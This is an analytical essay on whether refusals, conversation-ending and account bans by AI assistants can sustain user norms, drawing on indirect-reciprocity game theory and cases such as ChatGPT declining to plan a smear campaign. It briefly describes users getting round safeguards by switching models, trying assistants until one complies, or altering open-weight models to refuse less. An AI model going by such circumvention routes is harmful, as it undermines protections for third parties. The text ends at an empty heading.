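# Can an AI assistant sustain norms by refusing users who break them? Indirect reciprocity, exclusion and the option to switch

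## The question and the game used to study it

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have a record of helping others and refuse those who lack one. The reward for helping comes later, from third parties who have heard about it, rather than from the person helped. In mathematical models of this process, the only penalty for wrongdoers is that others refuse to help them. AI assistants now refuse people too, by declining requests and ending conversations, and their providers close accounts. Could such refusals sustain norms of conduct among users, as refusals between people do in the models? One difficulty is that a refused user can switch to another assistant.

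Something close to this happened in mid-October 2025, when a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the plan included complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and accusations that Takaichi had far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators then found one of the campaign's hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes on the planned themes.

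The user's status reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own machines. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) names such models as the likely substitute, but nobody has shown which model did which part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that a growing number of bad actors seemed to use several models.

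A refusal like this one might support a norm in four ways:

- Deterrence: the user loses something of value, and expects to lose it again after another breach.
- Information: other people learn who broke the norm and adjust their own dealings with that person.
- Expressed disapproval: the refusal conveys that the conduct is wrong, which may move people even if nothing else happens to them.
- Denial of means: the harmful task does not get done, or gets done worse.

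The Takaichi case went badly on most of these counts. ChatGPT's refusal apparently did not deny the operators the means to run their campaign, because they had other tools. The user lost little at first, kept using ChatGPT for other work, and was banned later. The public learned of the episode four months afterwards, from a report that identified the user only as an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The campaign flopped, with single-digit views for its YouTube videos and at most 108 for a meme on Pixiv, but no evidence links its failure to the refusal. According to the user, social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

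Game models mainly address deterrence and information. They are of little use for studying denial of means, which depends on how good the next-best tool is. They also leave out disapproval as such, since their players respond only to payoffs. Disapproval and payoffs may be linked, however. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, suggests that people care about praise and blame probably because material consequences so often follow. If that is right, disapproval from an assistant whose refusals have no material consequences should lose its force over time.

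### The donation game

Most of this work uses the donation game. One player, the donor, can give up c to provide another player, the recipient, with a larger benefit b. Game theorists call doing this "cooperating" and not doing it "defecting". If b is 3 and c is 1, a donor who cooperates loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, for a total gain of 2. If the donor defects, both stay at 0. The donor therefore does better by defecting in a single encounter that nobody else hears about, whoever the recipient is.

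The same holds if both players are donor and recipient at once:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 2 | You get −1 |
| You defect | You get 3 | You get 0 |

A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 0 each while two cooperators get 2 each. This makes the game a simple case of the prisoner's dilemma.

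Classical game theory assumes players who reason their way to the best move. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, drops that assumption and studies how strategies spread through a population. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe two interpretations of this spread in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. In the biological interpretation, successful types have more offspring. In the cultural one, people copy those who do better than themselves. Only the cultural interpretation makes sense for the users of an assistant.

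Copying alone does not sustain cooperation. In a population of N people of whom i cooperate, a cooperator's average payoff is b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector's is bi/(N − 1) (Nowak, 2006, *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*). With 101 people and 51 cooperators, a cooperator averages 0.50 and a defector 1.53. People therefore copy the defectors, and the average payoff falls from 2, when everyone cooperates, towards 0.

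In a very large population, the share x of cooperators changes at the rate −cx(1 − x). This follows from the replicator equation, under which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The rate does not depend on the benefit b, because defectors receive help as often as cooperators do. Raising b from 3 to 300 would make a cooperative population much richer but would not slow the decline of cooperation. Help can reward good conduct only if it depends on conduct, and refusing to help defectors can create that dependence.

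In these models, the intensity of selection, β, sets how closely people follow payoffs. In a common version, one person looks at another and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns. If a cooperator looks at a defector who earns 1 more, the cooperator switches with probability 0.5 at β = 0, about 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.73 at β = 1. At β = 10, the cooperator is almost certain to switch.

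A refusal can affect behaviour in such a model only by changing what people earn, and therefore Δ. When β is low, a small loss has little effect on what people do. The same loss can be decisive at very high β if it makes defectors earn less than cooperators. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) adds AI agents to a population of this kind and interprets low β as a society slow to change. Whether its refusing AI does better than one that helps everybody depends on β.

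Earlier experiments with games on networks had found little sign that people copy those who earn more. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 participants play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with four neighbours. 80 participants could see what their neighbours earned, and 64 could see only what their neighbours did. Cooperation fell from about half to around 30% in both groups, but participants who saw earnings tended to copy neighbours who earned more, and this tendency was stronger when the gap in earnings was wider.

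Imitation thus looks like a fair approximation where people can see what others earn, but users of an assistant seldom see what others gain by misusing it or lose when it refuses them. More generally, *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* reports that experiments have led some theorists to conclude that human imitation differs a good deal from what the models assume, and that cooperation does not rise as the models predict.

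### Reputation and the three strategies

When people have reputations, others can decide whether to help them based on how they have behaved. In the standard set-up, strangers meet in random pairs and may never meet again. One of them, the donor, can help the other, and some onlookers see what the donor does and may tell others. Nowak compares direct exchange of favours to barter and reputation to money, because a good name earned from one person can be spent with another. The simplest models label everyone either good or bad. An assessment rule determines which acts earn which label, and rules differ on, for example, whether refusing to help a bad person is itself bad.

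Three strategies recur throughout the literature. Unconditional cooperators always help, unconditional defectors never do, and discriminators help people with a good reputation and refuse people with a bad one. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, write each strategy as two probabilities, the first of helping a good recipient and the second of helping a bad one, so the three strategies are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Only discriminators give people a reason to care about their reputation. A donor who defects saves 1, but if a discriminator later refuses them because of it, they forgo 3 and end up 2 worse off than if they had helped.

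When discriminators succeed, they can create the conditions for defectors to return. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, ran long simulations with occasional random changes of strategy and found endless cycles. Discriminators drove out defectors, unconditional cooperators drifted up in number while there were few defectors left to refuse, and then defectors returned and exploited them. An assistant that serves everybody would presumably act like those unconditional cooperators, even if its makers meant well.

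These cycles also show how much it takes to sustain a norm. People must do better by keeping it than by breaking it, and this must remain true after some have tried breaking it. Sigmund calls a rule stable if no dissident minority can do better and spread. The outcome can depend on the starting point, since discriminators may persist when they are common but fail to take over when they are rare. Stopping one bad act is neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain a norm. Even if ChatGPT's refusal had stopped the campaign against Takaichi, the norm would be no stronger unless the people planning the next campaign expected to end up worse off for trying.

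### The outside option

The calculations so far assume that a person whom a discriminator refuses gets no help elsewhere. An outside option is what that person can still get from another source. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews the idea for animals that can leave a partner or evict one. Only the best alternative counts, and an animal has in effect no outside option if all its alternatives are worse than staying with no share of the gains.

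How much someone loses by being excluded depends on their outside option. The person in the earlier example saved 1 by defecting and then missed a benefit of 3. If another source supplies 2 of the 3, they lose only 1, which cancels what they saved by defecting. If it supplies all 3, they lose only the effort of switching.

The threat of eviction restrains subordinates in some animals but not in others. Coral-dwelling gobies live in groups ranked by size, and a dominant fish drives out a subordinate that grows too close to its own size. Subordinates stop feeding as they near that limit. Banded mongooses also evict subordinates, yet subordinate females go on breeding. *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* gives two likely reasons. Pregnant females could usually return to the group if they aborted their litter, and dominants frequently evicted females who were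 not pregnant, so not breeding gave a subordinate little protection.

Cant names three factors that decide whether a threat works: impact, accuracy and perception. The mongooses' threat is weak in impact and accuracy. The mongooses are more like a banned user who returns with a new account than one who moves to a rival assistant, but either user's loss is short. Cant also observes that the most effective threats rarely need to be carried out, so the number of refusals and bans, whether large or small, is not evidence of whether a provider deters anyone.

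### Where the analogy is loose

The donor in the game is a peer who may need help later and so has a reputation to protect. An assistant provides a service, paid or free, and will not ask the user for help. This makes refusal easier in one respect. A person who refuses to help a wrongdoer may look like a wrongdoer to onlookers and suffer for it, whereas the artificial agents that Pires and Santos model keep a fixed strategy regardless of how well they do.

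In another respect it makes refusal harder. Refusing saves the donor 1 in the game, so donors are tempted to refuse too often. A company that sells access earns money by serving people, so it is tempted to refuse too rarely. Cant treats a threat to end a relationship as credible only when ending it would leave the threatener better off than continuing. By that standard, a provider's threat to drop a paying customer is credible where the customer brings legal trouble or bad press, and less credible elsewhere.

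The offence also differs. In the donation game, the offence is failing to help another player, and everyone who keeps the norm also gains from it, which is why each member of a cooperative population earns 2. The norm that a user breaks may instead protect the assistant, the provider or a third party. Someone planning a smear campaign against a foreign politician gains nothing, or nothing they would notice, when there are fewer such campaigns, so only the deterrent gives them a reason to keep the norm.

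Pires and Santos, who urge caution in drawing policy from game models, note that a system that opts not to cooperate is fundamentally different from one that actively defects. They also see an ethical problem in letting autonomous systems dictate which actions are acceptable. The donation game has only one way of not cooperating, which leaves the recipient at 0, no worse off than before. But a user who has built months of work around an assistant and then loses it can end up worse off than before they adopted it. For such a user, the deterrent would be stronger than the model implies, and a mistaken refusal would do more damage.

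## What a refusal costs the user today

When an AI assistant refuses a request, the user usually loses a few seconds or minutes. Losing an account can be much worse, but the company, not the assistant, decides whether to close one. The table shows how the main sanctions work for Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

| | Who decides | What the user loses | For how long | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
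| Declining a request | Claude, or an automatic safeguard | One answer | Until the next request | Normally nobody outside Anthropic |
| Ending a conversation | Claude | The ability to add to one conversation | For good, but a new conversation can start at once | Normally nobody outside Anthropic |
| Suspending or closing an account | Anthropic | All access through that account | As long as Anthropic chooses | Normally nobody outside Anthropic, except the authorities in child sexual abuse cases |

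### Declining a request

After a refusal, a user can rephrase the request, ask for something else or give up. Some refusals come from automatic safeguards rather than the model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, these safeguards may block or limit certain outputs, and running into one "does not by itself indicate a violation". Someone testing a client's network with permission may trigger the same safeguard as an intruder, so a refusal is weak evidence about the person who received it.

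Claude mostly refuses because of what the user is asking for now, whereas a discriminator goes by people's earlier conduct. Claude helps with harmless questions and refuses dangerous ones, whatever the person's record. ChatGPT seems to have done the same in the Takaichi case. Such refusals may deny people the means to do harm, but they do not make later help depend on earlier conduct, so on their own they cannot reproduce the incentive in models of indirect reciprocity.

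Anthropic offers a few users something like a good reputation. People who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply to verification programmes, and those who qualify get adjusted safeguards for work that could be used for good or harm. They have a status to protect that ordinary users lack, because they could presumably lose the extra access through misconduct.

A refusal has almost no consequences for a user who accepts it, but a user who keeps trying to get around it may give Anthropic grounds to close the account. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking, which means wording instructions to defeat a model's safeguards, unless it has given permission beforehand.

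### Ending a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations, at first only in its consumer chat apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), Claude may do this only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

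When the assistant ends a conversation, the user can send no more messages in it. Their other conversations are unaffected, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there. Anthropic kept this option so that people would not lose important long-running conversations. It would be an odd design for a deterrent, since the user loses almost nothing.

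Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of exploratory work on AI welfare, in case models have interests that people can harm. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, call it the first product decision motivated by that possibility. Anthropic added that the feature had broader relevance to alignment and safeguards, but did not state deterrence as an aim. Some deterrence would still serve the welfare aim, because an abusive user who opens a new chat and starts again has only moved the abuse to another conversation.

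In simulated conversations that Anthropic ran before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful exchanges when it had the option. It did so mostly when users persisted with abuse or harmful requests after it had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. The requests it consistently resisted included sexual content involving minors and information that would enable large-scale violence. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. The sanction may still be likely for the few people it targets, but the announcement gives no figure for how often persistent abusers encounter it.

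In Nowak's terms, this sanction is closer to barter than to money, because Claude reacts to what the user has done in that same conversation. Hardly anything carries over to the next one. Goldstein and Lederman point out that an instance, one running copy of the model in a single conversation, does not remember what happened to another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) mentions that Claude has an optional memory that can carry context between chats, but an abusive user could presumably leave it off.

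A user loses a few seconds when Claude ends a conversation, but Goldstein and Lederman suggest that Claude might lose far more. They argue that if anything about a language model has interests, it is the instance, because beliefs and desires are coherent within a conversation but not across conversations. The instance's life, if it has one, then more or less ends with the conversation. This argument assumes that such a system could have interests and that survival consists in psychological continuity, both of which are contested. They also concede that the end of a chat could be more like dreamless sleep if the company keeps the conversation and someone later resumes it.

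### The rule against abusing Claude

Anthropic's revised usage policy, announced on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), took effect on 12 November 2026. It forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the rule is for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or testing and research. Anthropic still enforces the rule mainly through Claude's ability to end conversations, which now extends to the coding tool Claude Code.

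Anthropic may ban a user for abusing Claude, although it has not undertaken to do so. The new clause against such abuse sets no penalty of its own, but a general provision covering every rule in the policy lets Anthropic warn a user it suspects of a violation or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. Journalists disagreed about whether offenders could lose their accounts, a question the policy text largely settles. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, warned that rude users risked "getting booted", whereas Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, noted that the wording did not explicitly mention bans. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the clause alone can lead to a suspension, but nothing in the policy exempts the clause from the general provision.

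The Stochastic Parrot, an automated site, also compared 13 headlines with the policy and rated 8 of them as stretched. Exaggeration could help the rule work, at least for a while, because a user who believes that cruelty to Claude leads to a ban has more reason to hold back than one who knows they can immediately start a new chat. The user would probably stop believing this after a first offence.

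The rule applies to everyone who sends input to Anthropic's models, including people who use another company's product built on Claude. But Anthropic has described the main means of enforcing it, the ability to end conversations, only for its own chat app and Claude Code. Elsewhere Anthropic would have to act against an account, and in another company's product the account with Anthropic usually belongs to that company, not the abusive user.

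Anthropic put the clause in the same list as its rules against bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. SmarterArticles considers that placement a statement, whatever the company intends. It also asks whether the rule protects the model, the user whose habits it might shape, or the people and future models that will deal with the consequences. If cruelty to chatbots makes people crueller to one another, the rule could support a norm between people even though the immediate target is a machine. Chris Donnelly, the chief executive of Searchable, backed the rule partly on those grounds.

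### How people treat chatbots

Searchable studied how Americans talk to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its sample was 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, about a third of US users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot, and 52% of the hostile messages were reactions to a chatbot that had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request.

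Most of this looks like the frustration that Anthropic exempts. The rule applies only to sustained, needless cruelty, so the share of users it could affect must be far smaller than one in three. The data also end before the rule took effect, so they do not show whether it has changed anyone's behaviour, though they could serve as a baseline for a later comparison.

Another 8% of the hostile messages followed a safety refusal or a lecture from the chatbot, so some users respond to refusals with insults. Without a count of the refusals that users took calmly, nobody can tell how common this is or whether refusals produce more hostility than they prevent.

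Chatbots solved 24% of users' problems when the users were insulting and 35% when they were not. The gap may mean that rude people get worse service, which would be a sanction of sorts and more immediate than any in Anthropic's policy, but it could equally arise because people swear at chatbots that have already failed them. Experiments that vary the tone of a prompt have had conflicting results. According to EconoTimes, a 2024 paper by Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite wording often lowered performance on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese. Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found the opposite in 2025. Over ten runs of a test with 50 multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite. Rudeness may therefore not worsen the answers a user gets, and may even improve them.

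Hostility also varies between people who face much the same sanctions. Men use 33% more derogatory language with chatbots than women do, according to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*. Users in New Jersey, the politest state, swear half as often as those in Nevada, the rudest. The chatbots' responses are unlikely to explain these differences. When people show restraint, it is probably more out of existing habit than fear of losing access.

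### Losing an account

Account suspension most closely resembles the exclusion in the game models. It can be based on past conduct, and it cuts off all later help through the account. It is also common. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

That total is hard to interpret. It predates the abuse rule and covers all kinds of violations, which can include using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. It counts accounts, and one person may open several. It also leaves out the offences that fear of a ban prevented, and judging deterrence would require that number.

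The policy sets no fixed penalties for particular offences. It forbids banned users to return through a new account, an existing one or somebody else's access, so the ban is meant to follow the person, but Anthropic has to recognise them to enforce it. According to ConductAtlas, a service that automatically tracks changes in companies' terms, the previous version of the policy mentioned throttling, suspension and termination, and the new one adds warnings and limits. A warning doesn't immediately restrict the user, but it makes the threat of a ban more believable and gives them a chance to stop.

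Other people seldom hear about a ban. In the policy, Anthropic commits to reporting child sexual abuse to the authorities, but it makes no similar commitment for other offences and does not mention telling rival companies. OpenAI publishes reports on some of the accounts it bans, but it did not name the user in the Takaichi case. Third parties who might want to refuse an offender therefore don't know whom to refuse, which removes most of what makes indirect reciprocity work.

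Anthropic even bars its customers from using its models to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying those people or getting their consent. The restriction makes sense, because secret scoring could do lasting damage to someone a model had misjudged. But discriminators depend on ratings of roughly this kind.

Companies sometimes respond to misuse by limiting everyone. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* reported that all paid Claude plans would have weekly caps from 28 August 2025, partly because some users shared accounts or ran the coding assistant continuously in the background. A cap may stop the overuse, but it also applies to subscribers who followed the rules, so it gives no one a new reason to follow them.

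### Where a refused user can go

How much a ban hurts a user depends on their alternatives. More people now have something to lose, since Americans are using chatbots more than ever, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. But the fee for a rival service is rarely a major obstacle. Claude's paid plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month in 2025. Someone who paid monthly and lost their account would lose at most one month's fee, and could spend the next month's on another assistant.

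Losing chat history may matter more. A user who leaves Claude loses its memory of earlier chats and has to explain their projects and preferences again. This could be serious for someone with months of work in progress, though it is trivial for someone who asks occasional questions. The switching cost is this loss plus the time and money spent on moving. It may be a weaker deterrent than it first appears, because the user bears it only once and then has access to help again.

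Rival companies have good reason to make switching easy. In May 2026 Anthropic moved subscribers' use of outside agent tools, such as OpenClaw, to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI used the change to court Anthropic's heaviest users. A company that welcomes a competitor's dissatisfied customers will probably take in some of its banned ones too, since it has no easy way to tell them apart. Outside tools may make switching easier still, because a user whose tool works with several companies' models can keep the same files and settings and change only the model.

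A user who moves to another large provider may run into similar rules. Anthropic's policy forbids running fake accounts or hiding who is behind a political message, the sort of work that ChatGPT refused to plan in the Takaichi case. But a provider's rules do not guarantee that its assistant will refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, although its policy already prohibited this. A persistent user can try one assistant after another and needs only one to comply. OpenAI suspects some bad actors of using several models, and they may be doing this.

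Users can also avoid providers altogether by running open-weight models. The makers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without an account. No provider can then end the conversation or ban the user, and some people alter the models so that they refuse less. A banned user who relies on one may lose little if the task is writing a few misleading posts, but more if it is programming that needs the best model available.

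A small model is enough for someone who wants to be cruel to a chatbot. In late September 2026 a project called the AI Torture Chamber provoked an outcry by steering open-weight models into producing text about their own suffering. According to SmarterArticles, the project took a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers had linked to pain and added it to the model's processing at increasing strength. At four times the baseline strength, a small Alibaba model running on a MacBook wrote that it felt as if it were drowning.

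These experiments did not involve Claude, so Anthropic could not have stopped them by ending a conversation or closing an account. Critics urged one another to report the project to GitHub, which hosted the code. GitHub told The Independent that it had not removed the content, and the newspaper reported that the site had added a warning instead.

So someone who uses Claude only to abuse it can easily switch to another assistant and has little to fear from a ban. The threat of a ban matters most to people who depend on Claude for other work, and they may have had little interest in abusing it anyway.

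## How refusing to help sustains cooperation when reputations spread

In the standard models of indirect reciprocity, people cannot leave for another group, and others hear about what they have done. A banned user can switch to another assistant, and others do not hear about what the user did. The models' conditions favour refusal, so a mechanism that fails under them is unlikely to work when users can switch.

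### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund gave every player a score that all the others could see. Players start at 0, gain a point when they help and lose a point when they refuse. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. One simulation had 100 players, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. On average each player took part in only 2.5 interactions per generation. After 166 generations every player used k = 0, which means helping anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

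In real life people know only some of the others' records. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator who helps unless they know the recipient to be a defector. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator pays c and receives b. A lone defector pays nothing and receives b from donors who have not heard of them, which gives an average of (1 − q)b. Discriminators earn more if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

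q > c/b.

If a recipient gains 3 from being helped (b) and the donor gives up 1 (c), donors must know more than a third of recipients' records to sustain cooperation. When they know half, a defector averages 1.5 and a discriminator, who refuses to help known defectors, averages 2. When they know only a fifth, the defector averages 2.4, which is more than the discriminator's 2, so others start to defect too.

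Knowing enough records is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. Discriminators lose something whenever they help a defector they do not recognise, so they need to meet one another often enough to make up for it. In the two-strategy game that Nowak describes, their share of the population has to exceed c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)), which is a half when q is 0.5 and three quarters when q is 0.4. People also need enough encounters to benefit from a good reputation. Nowak and Sigmund's fuller model requires more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average, which is 5 when q is 0.5 and 11 when q is 0.4.

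Word of mouth works badly in large groups. When about 10 randomly chosen players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Gossip among the millions of people who use an assistant would presumably have very little effect. The provider's own records are much better. The provider's q may be close to 1 for an account it has watched for months, while the q of a rival company that has never heard of the user is close to 0.

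### The flaw in image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund themselves noticed that under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses a reputation point for it. Suppose Ann refuses Dan, a known defector, and saves 1 unit of payoff. Ben sees only that Ann refused somebody, so he refuses her, and she misses a benefit of 3 units. Ann would have done better to help Dan. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone helps Dan and he has no reason to change. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes this problem as image scoring's "Achilles heel".

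Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that take a player's own score into account. Some players helped anyone while their own score was low, to raise it. Players still cooperated in 70 to 80% of interactions, but unconditional defection became the most common single strategy because defectors benefited from this indiscriminate help.

The defect has no effect as long as nobody makes mistakes, because a population of discriminators then contains no one to refuse. One accidental failure to help is enough to start a chain of refusals. Whoever refuses the person who slipped up gets a worse score, so the next donor refuses the refuser, and so on. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theoretical work showed image scoring does not stabilise cooperation once players sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

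### Four assessment rules

Observers can avoid this problem by considering whom the donor refused. Four rules dominate the literature:

| | Donor helps a good person | Donor refuses a good person | Donor helps a bad person | Donor refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
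| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose Dan refuses to help Eva, who has a good reputation. Dan then gets a bad reputation under all four rules. If Ann, in turn, refuses to help Dan, she keeps her good reputation under simple standing and stern judging but loses it under image scoring and shunning.

If Ann had helped Dan instead, observers would have called her good under image scoring and simple standing, but bad under stern judging and shunning. Under shunning, then, Ann loses her good reputation by meeting Dan, whether or not she helps him.

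Ben, a discriminator, meets Ann after her refusal. Under simple standing and stern judging, he helps her, so only Dan has lost anything. Under image scoring and shunning, he refuses her and becomes bad himself, and the next person to meet Ben has the same problem.

This helps explain why shunning does poorly in some models. In Pires and Santos's 2024 model, shunning failed to sustain cooperation without AI agents, even with a benefit of 8.

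Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge people who help someone with a bad reputation. If a company took on a user whom a rival had banned, observers would think worse of the company under stern judging but not under simple standing.

Observers could also decline to judge a donor who deals with a bad person. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* examines this rule, called Staying, under which the donor keeps their existing reputation. Discriminators then always do better than unconditional cooperators, and the population ends up as either all discriminators or all defectors. It ends up as all discriminators from a wider range of starting points than under any of the four rules in the table. Under image scoring, by contrast, the numbers of discriminators and unconditional cooperators drift until defectors take over.

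### The leading eight

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation. In their model, the verdict on a donor depends on the donor's own reputation, the recipient's reputation and whether the donor helped. These make eight possible situations, and an assessment rule assigns a verdict of good or bad to each, so there are 256 possible assessment rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa combined each of these with 16 rules for when to help, which gave 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, which game theorists call the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by other strategies.

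The eight rules give the same verdict in five of the eight possible situations. In four of these, anyone who helps a good person becomes good and anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad, whatever their own reputation was before. In the fifth, a good person refuses a bad one and stays good. The rules differ on the other three situations: a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps a bad one, and a bad person who refuses a bad one. Each of these three has two possible verdicts, which makes eight rules.

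Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, but image scoring and shunning are not, because under them a person who justifiably refuses to help loses their good reputation. People who enforce the norm then do worse than those who ignore offences, as Ann did under image scoring.

When everybody follows one of the leading eight rules, almost every interaction is cooperative. Early analyses assumed that errors were extremely rare. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) works out when these rules are stable with more frequent errors. It checks the result numerically for two of them, simple standing and stern judging, in a demanding case where the benefit of helping is only a quarter larger than the cost. Stability still depends on how often people fail to help by mistake, misperceive an act or assign the wrong label.

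### Withholding help from people who do not contribute

An assistant that refuses a user over a smear campaign is withholding help as the penalty for an offence that has nothing to do with helping. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) modelled this kind of penalty in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*.

The second-order free rider problem arises when punishing people takes time or money. Suppose some members of a group punish those who do not contribute to a common project. Everyone benefits from the extra contributions, including "second-order free riders", who contribute but leave the punishing to others. Because they spend nothing on punishment, they do better than the punishers. The number of punishers then falls, until people can stop contributing without fear of punishment.

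Panchanathan and Boyd's model has two stages. In the first, which happens only once, each member of a group of n people can give up C to create a benefit B, which the other members share equally. In the second, one randomly chosen member needs help in each period, and every other member can give up c to provide them with b. After each period another follows with probability w, so the second stage lasts 1/(1 − w) periods on average. Everyone knows what everyone else has done.

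All members start in good standing. Those who do not contribute in the first stage are in bad standing for life. Contributors lose their good standing if they later fail to help someone in good standing, but they can regain it by helping in a later period. Nobody loses standing by refusing a person in bad standing.

Each member follows one of three strategies. Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone. Shunners contribute and try to help only people in good standing. (Despite their name, Shunners use a standard much closer to simple standing than to the shunning rule.) When Cooperators and Shunners intend to help, they fail with probability e.

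In a population of Shunners, a Defector saves C in the first stage but gets no help in the second. Defectors therefore cannot spread if

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c)(1 − we) > C.

The left side is what a Shunner can expect to gain from mutual aid. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, groups have 100 members and last 20 periods on average, help gives the recipient 2 and takes 1 from the helper, and 5% of attempts to help fail. The left side is about 17.9, far more than the contribution of 5. An average of about 5.5 periods would have been enough.

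The Shunners also have to do better than the Cooperators, who contribute but never refuse anyone. They do, because some contributors fail to help by accident and are in bad standing for a while. When one of these contributors needs help, a Cooperator helps and loses c, while a Shunner refuses and loses nothing, without harming its reputation. Shunners therefore need no extra incentive to refuse. With costly punishment, the same mistakes would create more occasions to punish and leave the punishers worse off. The loss from refusing falls on the group as a whole, because each refusal means that someone goes without help worth more than c.

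Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute in the first stage and then never help. In a simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down when such people appear. Under Panchanathan and Boyd's rule, however, they would lose their good standing the first time they failed to help. In the example above, they could expect about 2 from the second stage, compared with nearly 18 for a Shunner. The objection therefore seems to apply mainly where people remember who contributed but not who helped afterwards.

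The condition does not include the benefit B, so exclusion can sustain a norm whenever people would lose more by being excluded than by following it, even if the norm does more harm than good. If the threat of losing an assistant were strong enough to enforce a sensible usage policy, it could also enforce a foolish one.

Such a norm is also hard to establish. Panchanathan and Boyd add a fourth strategy, the Reciprocator, who takes part in mutual aid but ignores whether others contributed in the first stage. A few Shunners among Reciprocators refuse to help them because the Reciprocators did not contribute. The Reciprocators see this as refusing people in good standing for no reason, so they refuse to help the Shunners in turn. The longer the mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunners lose.

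Shunners may still spread through chance fluctuations within groups or competition between groups, but they cannot simply grow from small numbers. An assistant needs no help from its users, so they cannot refuse to help it in turn, but its provider could lose customers if the assistant enforces a norm that most of them do not recognise.

### Experimental evidence and the comparison with punishment

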